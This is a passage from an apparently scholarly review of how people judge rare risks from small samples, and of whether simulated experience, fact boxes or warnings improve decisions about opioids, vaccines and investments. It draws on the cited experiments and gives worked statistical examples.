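| Outcomes recalled | Average estimate, extremes favoured | Typical error, extremes favoured | Typical error, recall at the true rate |
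|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

(The typical error is the root mean square error. Recall at the true rate gives 3.2 on average.)

In this example, favouring extremes improves accuracy only with eight or more recalled outcomes. Nobandegani and colleagues make the general point that Lieder and colleagues' formula is optimal only for large samples, and propose a version that accounts for the number of recalled outcomes. With two recalled outcomes, their version lowers the share of 32s in the example only from 50% to 48%, so it barely reduces the error.

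The theory explains how a person could overweight a rare event without misjudging its probability. When people recall very few outcomes, the average estimate is far too high, and Nobandegani and colleagues show that their model with two outcomes reproduces the pattern of risk taking that prospect theory attributes to its weighting function. This shows that the model fits known choices, but it is not direct evidence of what comes to mind. The theory also conflicts with the small-samples model of repeated choice, in which people recall past rounds at random.

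### When memory can make up for a small sample

People can over-remember a rare event only if they have met it. Suppose they choose between the sure 3 and the 10% chance of 32 by comparing averages, but each 32 they have seen counts double in memory:

| Draws from the gamble | Never see the 32 | Take the gamble, accurate memory | Take the gamble, each 32 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 52% | 52% |
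| 20 | 12% | 61% | 88% |
| 50 | 1% | 57% | 89% |

At seven draws, better memory for the 32 doesn't change choices, because people who have seen it even once already prefer the gamble and the rest have no 32 to remember. With 20 draws, doubling changes the choice of everyone who saw the 32 exactly once. Over-remembering can therefore affect choices most when people have sampled enough to see the rare event but have seen it too few times for it to decide their choice by itself.

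When the prize is much rarer, most people who draw seven times never see it, so the group as a whole will underweight it no matter how strongly the few who saw it remember it.

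## When stopping early is a mistake

Stopping after a small sample isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who draws seven times from each button and then picks the worse one has made an error, but stopping there may still have been sensible if further draws weren't worth making. Whether they stopped too early depends on how much time, effort or money another draw takes, how much they gain by choosing well, and what they believed about the options beforehand.

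Let V(n) be the expected value of the option that looks best after n draws, given those draws and the person's prior beliefs, and let each draw cost c. The person should stop if, for every number k of further draws,

E[V(n + k)] − V(n) ≤ c × k.

In words, they should stop when no amount of further sampling would, on average, improve the choice by more than it costs. (A complete version also covers plans that allow the person to stop partway through the k draws.)

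Looking only one draw ahead can lead people to stop too early. Suppose someone who goes by averages is choosing between a sure 3 and a .1 chance of 32, and has seen one 32 in five draws. The gamble's average is 6.4, and a 0 on the next draw would lower it only to 5.3. That draw can't change the choice, so it has no value by itself. But six zeros after the first five draws would lower the average to 2.9, so a longer search could change the choice.

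Prior beliefs matter because another draw is useful only if the person thinks it might show something new. Someone who has seen seven 0s and seven 3s, and is certain that the buttons have no other outcomes, has no reason to keep sampling. Stopping is right given those beliefs, and only someone who knows that 32 is also possible can tell that it was too soon.

In *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, Hertwig (2011) considers this trade-off as one of three explanations for early stopping. The others are that people don't realize how samples can mislead them, and that small samples have advantages. He warns that finding the best stopping point can take more knowledge and computation than an ideal chooser with no limits on time would need. To apply the inequality, a person must work out how outcomes they haven't seen yet would change their choice, so it is better as a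 standard for judging a search than as a description of how people think.

### How often a small sample points to the better option

Hertwig and Pleskac used their 1,000 simulated pairs of random gambles to measure accuracy as well as the amplification effect. A person who always takes the gamble with the higher sample average picks the better gamble about 60% of the time after one draw from each, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds only two percentage points to accuracy. According to Hertwig, reaching 95% takes about 100 draws.

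The first five draws improve on a coin toss by 28 points, and the next 95 add only 17, so people with other uses for their time have good reason to stop early.

### Few samples when time is scarce

People who decide quickly can also move on to the next decision sooner. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (*One and Done?*, 2014) calculated how many samples bring the most reward over a long series of decisions. People imagine these samples rather than drawing them by pressing a button. For instance, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one or more possible traffic conditions, with likelier ones coming to mind more often, and take the route that was better in most of them.

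Suppose that acting on a decision takes five seconds, imagining a case takes one, and a right or wrong choice gains or loses one point. If easy and hard decisions are equally common, the results are:

| Cases imagined per decision | Correct | Decisions in 120 seconds | Average net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 15 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 12 | 5.1 |

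Even someone who knew the probabilities exactly would choose correctly only 75% of the time, so imagining one case provides most of the possible improvement over guessing. Vul and colleagues found that when gains and losses are equal, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

This result doesn't carry over easily to rare events. In the calculation, every error is equally bad, so none can be a disaster. The imagined cases also come from beliefs that already include every outcome at its correct probability, whereas someone pressing an unmarked button may not know that an outcome exists. Vul and colleagues cite statisticians' advice that 2,500 samples or more may be needed to avoid neglecting rare events.

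People don't seem to decide quickly even when that works best. *Information Costs in Sample-Based Decisions* (McCaughey, 2023) reports experiments in which arrows pointing up or down appeared one by one, and people judged which direction was more common in the source of the arrows, or which of two sources had more upward arrows. In a session of fixed length, they would have done best by deciding quickly and moving on, but they waited for far too many arrows. Competing with a fast virtual rival sped them up, but most of the effect disappeared once the rival was gone. When people paid money for each arrow instead, they bought too many at some prices and too few at others. These tasks had no rare outcomes, but the results count against the idea that people always stop too soon.

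### Whether a small sample can beat a large one

Fiedler and Kareev (2006), in *Does decision quality (always) increase with the size of information samples?*, claim that small samples can lead to more correct choices than large ones, even without counting the time saved. In their model, people choose only when the evidence in the sample exceeds a fixed threshold. Small samples are more often extreme, so they exceed the threshold more often.

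Two people are judging which way a coin is biased, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. One gives an answer only if at least 80% of the tosses land the same way, while the other picks whichever side came up more often.

| Rule | Tosses | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% must agree | 5 | 34% | 9% | 58% |
| At least 80% must agree | 20 | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |
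| Majority | 5 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Majority | 20 | 76% | 13% | 12% |

Under the 80% rule, five tosses give nearly seven times as many right answers as 20. Cahan (2010), in *Decision Quality (Always) Increases With the Size of Information Samples*, objects that this advantage depends on a statistically invalid rule and a particular way of scoring decisions. The example supports both points. The 80% rule requires the same proportion of matching tosses from 20 as from five, although 14 heads out of 20 are better evidence than four out of five, if only because the sample is larger.

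Getting 14 heads in 20 tosses is stronger evidence than getting four in five, because heads lead by eight rather than three. Under the majority rule, which accepts weaker agreement, 20 tosses do better than five. Even under the 80% rule, five tosses do worse than 20 if a wrong answer loses more than about 3.3 times what a right one earns.

In *Clarifying the Advantage of Small Samples*, Fiedler and Kareev (2011) reply that Cahan confuses how people should decide with how they do, and that people often ignore sample size. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of how people decide, but the model is weak as advice, because a person who can lower their threshold as evidence accumulates has no reason to prefer the small sample.

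The experimental evidence that small samples improve accuracy is also disputed. Evans and Buehner (2011), in *Small samples do not cause greater accuracy*, argue that people may have stopped early when the outcomes were already clear, so small samples accompanied accurate choices without causing them. They add that in the second experiment, larger samples gave greater accuracy until Fiedler and Kareev artificially reduced the data. Kareev and Fiedler (2011), in *Judge for Yourself*, reject these criticisms.

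### Changing conditions

When conditions change, old outcomes can mislead, so a person who relies on a few relevant outcomes may do better than one who averages all of them. Hertwig and Pleskac describe this argument for bees. Nectar is plentiful in some patches of a field and scarce in others, so a bee can judge its current patch better from the last few flowers it visited than from an average over the whole field.

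In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev compared strategies across many kinds of changing environments. Using only the past rounds that followed the same sequence of outcomes as the current one worked better than using the latest rounds. Suppose a button repeatedly gives 1, 1, −1, and the alternative gives 0. Someone who goes by the overall average presses every time and earns a third of a point per round, while someone who checks what came next when the last two outcomes occurred before learns to skip the −1 and earns two thirds.

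This is a reason to base each choice on a few past outcomes, but a person still needs to collect many to find enough past situations that match the present one. Also, the probabilities in the sampling experiments never change, so old draws are as informative as new ones.

### A rare loss that small samples hide

None of these arguments covers cases where a rare outcome is large enough to determine which option is better. Hertwig and Pleskac drew the probabilities in their random gambles uniformly from 0 to 1, so about 40% of the gambles have an outcome with a probability of .2 or less, but only 2% have one with a probability of .01 or less. None of the gambles includes a loss.

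Their accuracy figures also count errors without weighting them by size. For most of their gambles, this probably makes small samples look worse than they are, since samples mislead most easily when the options are almost equally good and a wrong choice loses little. When a gamble carries a rare, large loss, it can make small samples look better than they are.

Suppose a button gives 1 with probability .99 and loses 200 with probability .01, and the alternative is to get nothing. The gamble's expected value is .99 − 2 = −1.01. After 20 draws, 82% of people have seen no loss (.99²⁰), so the button seems to pay 1 every time. If everyone goes by the sample average, the better option wins this often:

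| Draws per gamble | Random pairs | 32 with .1, or a sure 3 | 1 with .99 and −200 with .01, or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 78% | 41% | 5% |
| 7 | 81% | 52% | 7% |
| 100 | 95% | 55% | 63% |

With the hidden loss, people who draw 68 times or fewer would do better to toss a coin. They are unlikely to discover their mistake soon after choosing, because 99 presses in 100 still win. In the choice between the 32 and the sure 3, even people who draw 100 times barely do better than a coin toss, but the wrong option yields only 0.2 points less on average, so a longer search would hardly be worthwhile.

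Whether 20 draws are too few for the button with the hidden loss still depends on the person's beliefs and the stakes. Suppose they start out believing there is a 10% chance that the button hides this loss, and that otherwise it always pays 1. Twenty wins in a row lower that chance only to 8.3%. If the loss exists, the next draw has a .01 chance of exposing it, and exposing it would save the person 1.01 points per press. For someone who will press the button once, that draw is therefore worth .083 × .01 × 1.01, or less than a thousandth of a point. For someone who must commit to 1,000 presses, it is worth 0.84 points, so 20 draws that are plenty for a single press can be far too few here.

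A more suspicious person needs much more evidence. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the button hides the loss should see 220 wins in a row before pressing it.

### When apparent underweighting is sound inference

People who have seen a rare event may also have good reason to choose differently from people who know its probability. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that a sample leaves the true probability uncertain. They measure this uncertainty with "statistical confidence", which is the probability, given the sample, that the choice researchers count as underweighting is the better one.

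In their example, a manager can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one that returns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Of five firms that have tried the new product, one succeeded. The new product is the better choice if its success rate θ is above one in six. If the manager considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, then after y successes in n attempts

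θ ~ Beta(y + 1, n − y + 1).

After one success in five trials, this distribution gives a 26% chance that the true success rate is below one in six. In that case, the manager does better to keep the old product, even though that choice counts as underweighting the rare success. If someone had told the manager that the success rate was exactly 20%, that chance would be zero.

The sample makes caution easier to defend here, but caution is still the wrong choice. The average of the distribution is two in seven, which makes the new product worth $3.4 million. In other cases, the choice that counts as underweighting is the right one. Suppose someone has pressed a button ten times and got nine 4s and one 0, and the alternative is a sure 3. Taking the gamble counts as underweighting the 0, but by the same formula it has an 80% chance of being the better choice.

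Klingebiel and Zhu compared three ways of learning about risky options, using 214 students and 299 online workers. Some people sampled, some saw a record of a sampler's draws, and others saw the frequencies from those draws presented as true probabilities. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible. The difference between seeing a record and reading probabilities explained 33% of the gap in choices between people who sampled and people who read probabilities. The experience of sampling explained the rest. People who sampled or saw records also responded more strongly to statistical confidence than people who read probabilities, and more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

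So some apparent underweighting is sensible, but this doesn't justify stopping before the rare event has appeared. The main analyses left out samples without the rare event and samples of fewer than five draws. Under the formula, someone who has seen only wins from the button with the hidden loss also has little reason to press it. If they know that a loss of 200 is possible and consider every probability of that loss equally likely, then after 20 wins in a row they should be only 10% confident that pressing is better than getting nothing.

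Confidence alone is also an unsafe guide when one error is much larger than the other. After 138 wins in a row, the same person would be 50% confident that pressing is better, but the expected value of a press would still be −0.44 and would become positive only after 200 wins. These numbers depend heavily on the prior, under which a 50% chance of losing 200 is as likely as a 1% chance. The person with a 10% suspicion could reasonably press after 20 wins or without seeing any.

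### When it is reasonable to stop early

Stopping after a few draws is reasonable when an unseen outcome is unlikely to matter much, either because the possible outcomes are similar or because the person will choose only once and for little money. In the 2004 experiment, for example, the worse option in each problem was worth at most 0.2 points less on average than the better one, a fraction of a cent.

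Stopping early is a mistake when drawing more samples takes little time, effort or money, the person has reason to suspect a rare outcome large enough to reverse the choice, and they will repeat the choice many times or can't undo it. Someone with no reason to suspect such an outcome may be reasoning well when they stop early, even if the outcome later harms them.

However, drawing more samples does not always help. If a side effect is as rare as 1 in 14,000, even another 1,000 patients would probably not include a case. If someone has already published the rate, looking it up takes far less effort and is far more informative.

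## Simulated experience in risk communication

Once researchers know how often a side effect occurs, they can print the rate in a leaflet or program a computer to simulate individual outcomes at that rate, which people draw or watch one after another. Psychologists call the second method simulated experience. It is appealing because people tend to trust what they have experienced, and a simulation can show them many cases in minutes without harming anyone.

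### How a simulation differs from a fact box

The simplest simulation works like the buttons in the laboratory. To show a side effect with a rate of 6 in 100, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each imaginary patient. If the number is below .06, the patient has the side effect. The user asks for the next patient until they have seen enough. Because the program starts from a known rate, its designer can speed up the draws, keep a running total or make the sample match the rate exactly.

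A fact box presents the same kind of statistics in a table, which lists a treatment's benefits and harms and shows how many people have each with and without the treatment. In an example from Hertwig and Wulff, the table compares children with a middle-ear infection who took antibiotics with those who took a sugar pill.

Odette Wegwarth and colleagues compared the two formats in four German trials on strong opioids, the class of painkillers that includes morphine. Their figures came from a systematic review of long-term use for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, give these rates:

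| Outcome of long-term use | People out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clearly less pain | 41 |
| Clearly better physical function | 60 |
| Constipation, nausea or vomiting | 65 |
| Dizziness | 27 |
| Falls or fractures | 8 |
| Misuse or addiction | 6 |

The fact box showed these numbers next to those for people who took other painkillers or a placebo. To make reading the table less passive, the researchers hid each number until the user moved the pointer over its cell. In the simulation, the user pressed a play button and watched the benefits and harms change over 12 months of treatment. The user could also move a slider to any point in the year and filter for single outcomes.

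This simulation differs from experiments in which people press unmarked buttons. Its rates came from the review, so nobody missed a harm through an unlucky sample. The simulation also showed when benefits and harms appear, while the fact box covered only one point in time. The rarest outcome, at 6 in 100, was hundreds of times more common than a vaccine side effect with a rate of 1 in 14,000.

### A vaccination simulation compared with text

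*Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the German trials, which concerned COVID-19. In spring 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 1,255 undecided, unvaccinated adults to an interactive simulation (604 people) or a written text with the same content (651). Both versions compared 100,000 vaccinated with 100,000 unvaccinated people in each of four age groups. They covered infections, hospital stays, intensive care and deaths, as well as possible side effects such as myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in younger men.

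Before and afterwards, participants rated on five-point scales how likely they were to get vaccinated and whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

| Change in rating | Simulation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to get vaccinated | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Less willing | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| Net change in willingness | +9.8% | +4.5% |
| More favourable view of benefits and harms | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Less favourable view | 7.3% | 11.0% |
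| Net change in view | +25.3% | +7.0% |

The simulation clearly did more than the text to change people's view of the vaccine, but its effect on willingness was smaller and less certain. About seven in ten people in each group did not change their answer, and the 4.2-point difference in the share who became more willing is of borderline statistical significance. By chance, 55% of the simulation group had started out thinking that the harms outweighed the benefits, against 48% of the text group. The effect is clearer after adjusting for differences between the groups before the trial (odds ratio 1.45, 95% interval 1.07 to 1.96).

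The trial doesn't show that experience caused the difference. A long text full of numbers is hard to read, and a good table might have worked as well as the simulation. Wegwarth and colleagues also did not test what people had learned or check who later got vaccinated.

### What the opioid trials found

The opioid trials are more informative on both points because they used a fact box for comparison and included a knowledge test and questions about behaviour nine months later. Each trial had 300 participants, half with each format.

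| Participants | Knowledge of the numbers right afterwards | Reported behaviour nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fact box better (59.4% of estimates correct, against 52.7%) | More stopped opioids after the simulation (15.3%, against 7.3%) |
| General practitioners | No clear difference | Strong opioids for 1.9 fewer patients per 100 after the simulation |
| Pain specialists | No clear difference | Strong opioids for 2.0 fewer patients per 100 after the simulation |
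| Pharmacists | Fact box better on two of six figures | No difference between the groups in the advice they gave |

Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks*, ran the trial with patients who had all taken strong opioids for at least three months. The patients estimated each of the six rates, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure (37 to 45 for pain relief). The fact box may have taught them more than the final scores show, because the reported gains imply that its users started at 22.7% correct and the simulation's users at 32.6%. However, the paper reports no difference between the groups at the start.

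Patients' views changed to a similar degree with both formats. Before the trial, 91% of patients thought the benefits of opioids outweighed the harms. Afterwards, 52% of the fact-box group and 45% of the simulation group still thought so, and about half of each group wanted to change their treatment. The groups differed more after nine months, when 57% of the simulation group reported that they had reduced or stopped their opioids, compared with 41% of the fact-box group. More of the simulation group had also started another therapy (40%, compared with 27%).

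This is the best evidence that a simulation can change what people do, but it isn't strong. Patients reported their own behaviour, and few stopped altogether (18 against 9). A fifth of the patients did not answer the follow-up. If none of them had changed their treatment, the shares who reduced or stopped would be 45% and 34%, a difference just short of significance.

In *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022), doctors in both specialties who had used the simulation reported slightly fewer prescriptions of strong opioids and somewhat fewer of weak ones (4.9 fewer per 100 patients among general practitioners and 3.2 among pain specialists). These figures come from the doctors' own reports, not from prescription records. The researchers showed each doctor, on a slider, the figures the doctor had given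 as intentions nine months earlier, and asked for corrections. They counted anyone who left the slider alone as having done exactly what they intended. Both groups answered this way, so the method doesn't by itself explain the difference, but an effect of two prescriptions per 100 patients needs a better measure.

The evidence that the simulation influenced pharmacists more than the fact box did is weak. Wegwarth and colleagues found that pharmacists who had used the simulation recommended three of four alternative treatments significantly more often than before, while those who had used the fact box did so for only one. But a significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differed. Some of the changes were also tiny, such as the rise in physiotherapy recommendations from 25.9 to 26.8 patients per 100.

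Pharmacists didn't learn the numbers very well from either format. They began by guessing that 84 in 100 patients get clear pain relief. After seeing that the figure was 41, they guessed 67 on average with the fact box and 73 with the simulation.

One reason may be that people hardly explored the simulation. Of the 150 patients who had the simulation, only 15 replayed it or used a filter, and fewer than 5% of the doctors did. The tendency to stop early thus carries over from the laboratory, even when people are learning about their own treatment. Stopping early did less harm here than in the button experiments because a single run showed the full rates.

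Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that the simulation changed behaviour because it showed harms building up over time. That is plausible, but it would mean the extra information was responsible rather than the experience of watching outcomes. Researchers could test this with a fact box that has columns for one, six and twelve months.

The description–experience gap does not predict these results well. If simulated experience made people underweight rare harms, it should have made opioids look safer, but patients' views shifted in the opposite direction. Most of the opioid harms were common, though, so underweighting the rare ones would have had little effect. In the vaccination trial, side effects were rare, but so were some of the dangers of going unvaccinated, such as death in younger people. Underweighting both could make a person either more or less willing to be vaccinated.

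### Problems that are hard to describe

Simulation has a clearer advantage when the description is hard to understand. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 8 with the disease and 99 without it would test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. Many people expect that such a person probably has the disease.

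A simulation can show a user people with positive test results, one at a time. After 20 of them, the user has seen one or two sick people on average, and almost no user has seen a sample in which most were sick. The sample is too small to tell 7.5% from 10%, but it is large enough to correct the belief that most people with a positive result are sick.

In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) studied when people judge probabilities better from experience than from description. Their working paper, *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, describes an experiment in which people with more and less statistical training answered seven well-known problems of statistical reasoning, with and without simulated outcomes. Even people with little training judged the probabilities accurately after a simulation. Later results on medical tests are mixed. Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues cite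 one study in which laypeople judged test results better from experience and two that did not confirm this finding.

### Simulated investments

Investors face a similar difficulty because average returns and standard deviations mean little to most people. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, compared a numerical description, a graph, simulated draws, and a "risk tool" that combined all three. Users of the tool divide money between a safe and a risky fund and draw possible results, which are added to a chart. People who had used it put more money into the risky fund, thought a loss was less likely, and recalled the average return and the chance of a loss more accurately.

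In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2014) wanted to rule out small samples as the cause. They described a share index to 105 students and had them choose among five investments based on it, ranging from a safe return to the index itself. The students then had to draw 130 yearly returns and choose again. 35% switched to a riskier investment and 16% to a safer one. Another group drew first and read the description afterwards, and their second choices showed no such shift, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the result.

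The students also estimated how likely various returns were, before the simulation and again after their first 30 draws:

| Yearly return of the index | True probability | Median estimate before | Median estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

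Most estimates improved, but the typical estimate of the chance of the rare, large loss fell from about right to half the true value. Missing the event can't explain this, because the typical student would have seen three such losses in 30 draws, or 10%. The average individual error for this loss still fell from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, so the simulation removed some very inaccurate guesses but left the typical student underestimating the risk. Bradbury and colleagues stress that students did not regret taking more risk, but they measured this after a single random return, which is weak evidence of how people would feel after a crash.

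The effects on investing may also be short-lived or absent. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017), in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, concluded that simulations seem to change how people perceive risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, ran a much larger test and did not find even the short-term effect. They rebuilt the four displays from 2013 and ran four online studies with 3,804 people, who divided money between a stock and a safe deposit for 20 periods.

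In the first study, the stock was the better investment on average. In the second, it had a 2% chance in each period of losing about 70% of its value, which made it slightly worse than the deposit. People without earlier practice put these shares of their money into the stock:

| Display | Ordinary stock | Stock with a rare crash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tool | 53% | 56% |
| Simulated draws | 50% | 52% |
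| Graph | 55% | 53% |
| Description | 51% | 47% |
| None | 52% | 53% |

With the ordinary stock, the display made no difference. With the rare crash, people who read the description were the most cautious, and those who used the risk tool invested the most. The description gave the expected final value of £100 in each option, £115.43 for the stock and £117.91 for the deposit, so readers could see which was better on average, while people who relied on draws couldn't tell until they had drawn a crash.

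Lejarraga and colleagues found no sign that inattentive participants, unclear instructions or low pay explained the missing effect. Their participants invested repeatedly, unlike those in the earlier studies, but the effect was also absent from their first investment. The 2013 result may therefore depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

### What 100 draws show of a 1-in-10,000 side effect

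The crash had a probability of 2%. Serious side effects of widely used medicines are often far rarer, and a simulation based on random draws can miss them. If a side effect has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no case in 100 draws is .9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

| Draws | See no case | Rate in the sample of someone who sees one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
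| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 30,000 |

If a side effect occurs in 1 in 10,000 patients, about 99 in 100 users of a simulation will not see it in 100 simulated patients. The remaining user will see it at 100 times its true rate or more. No user gets an accurate impression of the risk, so a leaflet stating the rate would serve them all better.

Animation speeds up sampling, but viewers can still miss rare events. In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar tested hypothetical outcome plots, animated charts that replace a static error bar with a rapid series of frames, each showing one possible value. Viewers judged more accurately how reliably one quantity exceeded another, but for most questions about a single quantity, the animation did about as well as static charts. Animation suits such comparisons because every frame provides relevant evidence. At two frames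 per second, a viewer would need more than four hours for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 side effect.

### Making a simulation representative

A designer could replace random draws with a fixed sequence that contains each outcome at its true rate. A sequence of 100 draws can do this for a side effect with a rate of 6 in 100, but not for one with a rate of 1 in 10,000, because it would either omit the side effect or show it at least 100 times too often. An accurate sequence would need at least 10,000 draws, and few users will make that many.

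The program can take over when the user stops sampling. In the 2013 risk tool, according to Bradbury and colleagues, people drew 14.5 times on average. The computer then added eight more draws and filled in the rest of the distribution at increasing speed, so people who stopped early still saw the full distribution. A rare event can still be easy to overlook in a complete chart, because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 forms a bar too short to see. In the study with the rare crash, the risk tool's chart did not make people more careful.

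Showing a written total after the draws is safer. It could read "1 of 10,000 people had this side effect, and your sample of 100 contained none". The total corrects the impression left by the sample and explains why the user saw no cases. But it is also a description, so a trial would need to compare the full display with the total alone to show whether the draws add anything. The laboratory experiments with matched samples found that even when a sample is accurate, people may not weigh a rare event as they would after reading its probability.

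The vaccination trial instead used groups of 100,000 people. At that scale, a side effect with a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces ten cases, so seeing a case doesn't depend on chance. A designer could also deliberately show one case to convey what the side effect is like, and state its rate separately. Mixing that case into a short run of ordinary outcomes would be misleading, because users would reasonably count it when estimating the rate.

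### Whether a changed intention is a better-informed one

A person makes an informed choice when they understand the main benefits and harms and choose in line with what matters to them. By this standard, a rise in willingness to get vaccinated is not a success in itself. Some of the 9.7% who became less willing after the simulation may have understood it and disliked a side effect they had not known about.

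Hertwig, one of the researchers on the vaccination trial, calls such simulations "boosts" in *Covid-19*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the trial, because they strengthen people's competence to decide. The trial can't confirm this because it didn't measure competence. The change in people's view of benefits and harms is closer to such a measure, but a more favourable view isn't necessarily more accurate. The 108 health workers in the trial, for whom vaccination was compulsory at the time, were more likely than other participants to take a more favourable view of the vaccine, but only about half as likely to become more willing to have it.

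For opioids, Wegwarth and colleagues recommend a descriptive format when the goal is exact knowledge and an informed choice, and a simulation when the goal is to get patients to reduce or stop risky drugs. That is a fair reading of their results, but it implies that the simulation's main advantage is persuasion. Guidelines caution against long-term opioids for this kind of pain, so moving patients off them will often be right, though not for everyone. Of the 205 patients whose pain impaired them most, 85% had already tried several other treatments, and the trial did not report whether patients who stopped opioids were better or worse off.

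A better argument for the simulation is that it may have helped people carry out a decision they had already made, which is easier to defend than steering them towards one. Right after the trial, equal shares of both groups intended to change their treatment. Nine months later, fewer people in the fact-box group had done so than had intended to, but the simulation group showed no such shortfall. Confirming this result would require medical records instead of self-reports, and a later check on whether patients still knew the numbers and were satisfied with their decisions.

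## Descriptions, warnings and prompts to keep searching

The effect of a risk description depends partly on what its readers have already seen. Many have been exposed to the risk for years, such as a patient who took a drug long before its label changed, or a homeowner who has lived by a river since childhood without seeing a flood. Others are still exploring their options when they read a leaflet or use an app.

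### Stated odds lose influence once feedback begins

People who had read the exact odds of a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 still moved towards that gamble after a few rounds of feedback. Feedback also reduces the influence of a rare gain. In *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, Erev and Marx describe 25 repeated choices between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 101 with probability .01 and otherwise 1, so both are worth 2 on average. People chose the gamble 55% of the time in the first five rounds, before they saw any outcomes, and 41% of the time with feedback, although the outcomes added nothing to the odds they had read. Royal (2016), in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, likewise found that people took more risk in repeated insurance choices than in a single choice about the same unlikely loss.

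People can keep taking a bad risk even when a description of it stays on the screen. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a simulated world for 400 rounds. A house in the safe village earned 10 points per round. A house in either of two risky villages earned about 15, but had a .009 chance per round of a disaster that cost hundreds of points. A panel showed these risks throughout. In half of the rounds, disasters cost so much that the risky villages were worth only 7.5 points per round on average. Students still chose them 48% of the time, compared with 59% when all three villages were equally good, so they responded only modestly to the change in damage. Every group had the panel, so the experiments can't show how people would have chosen without it.

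Relabelling information can change how people use it without stopping them from relying on a few experiences. In *The common origin of both oversimplified and overly complex decision rules*, Bonder, Erev and colleagues (2023) gave 325 people three cues to help them choose between the status quo and a risky alternative. When the researchers described the cues as recommendations from three experts, people followed the majority more often, even when following one expert would have been best. Their choices still looked as if they relied on a small sample of past rounds.

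### Warnings before and after safe experience

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether a warning works better if people read it before they have had good experiences with a risk. Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents with probability .999 and lost $15 with probability .001. All the students read the same warning, which gave the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 and explained that this was the only way to lose money. Half read it before the first round, and the other half read it after round 50 with a note that it had been true from the start.

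From round 51 on, both groups had read the warning. In the second and third experiments, they had also seen the same outcomes, because the screen showed what both buttons paid. Fifty rounds without a loss are no reason to doubt the warning, since with a 0.1% chance of loss per round, 95% of people would see none (.999⁵⁰). Someone who used all the information correctly would therefore make the same choices from round 51 on, whether they read the warning before the first round or after the fiftieth.

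In the second experiment, with 67 people, those who read the warning earlier took the risk in 53% of the last 50 rounds, while those who read it later took it in 80%. The first two experiments excluded the few people who experienced the loss, which could have distorted the comparison. The third, with 46 people, avoided this by announcing losses only at the end. The rates were 46% for those who read the warning earlier and 71% for those who read it later.

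Habit explains part of the difference. People tended to repeat their earlier choices, and the late group had spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that this history accounts for about 80% of the difference immediately after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% over the last 50 rounds. The rest is a lasting difference in how willing the two groups were to take the risk.

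In a fourth experiment, 60 people only watched outcomes for the first 50 rounds and then began to choose. The timing of the warning now made no significant difference, and even those who had read it first took the risk 77% of the time. An early warning therefore seems to work only if people make a decision soon after reading it. Simulated experience may also weaken a warning if people read a rate and then watch dozens of harmless outcomes. This is an inference from comparing separate experiments.

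More caution wasn't necessarily better in this game, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average. To find out what informed people wanted, Barron and colleagues described both buttons in full to 50 others and had them commit to 100 plays. When they had to choose one button for all the plays, 28% chose the risky one, and when they could divide the plays, they gave it 24% of them. The early warning thus brought choices closer to those of fully informed people, though some difference remained.

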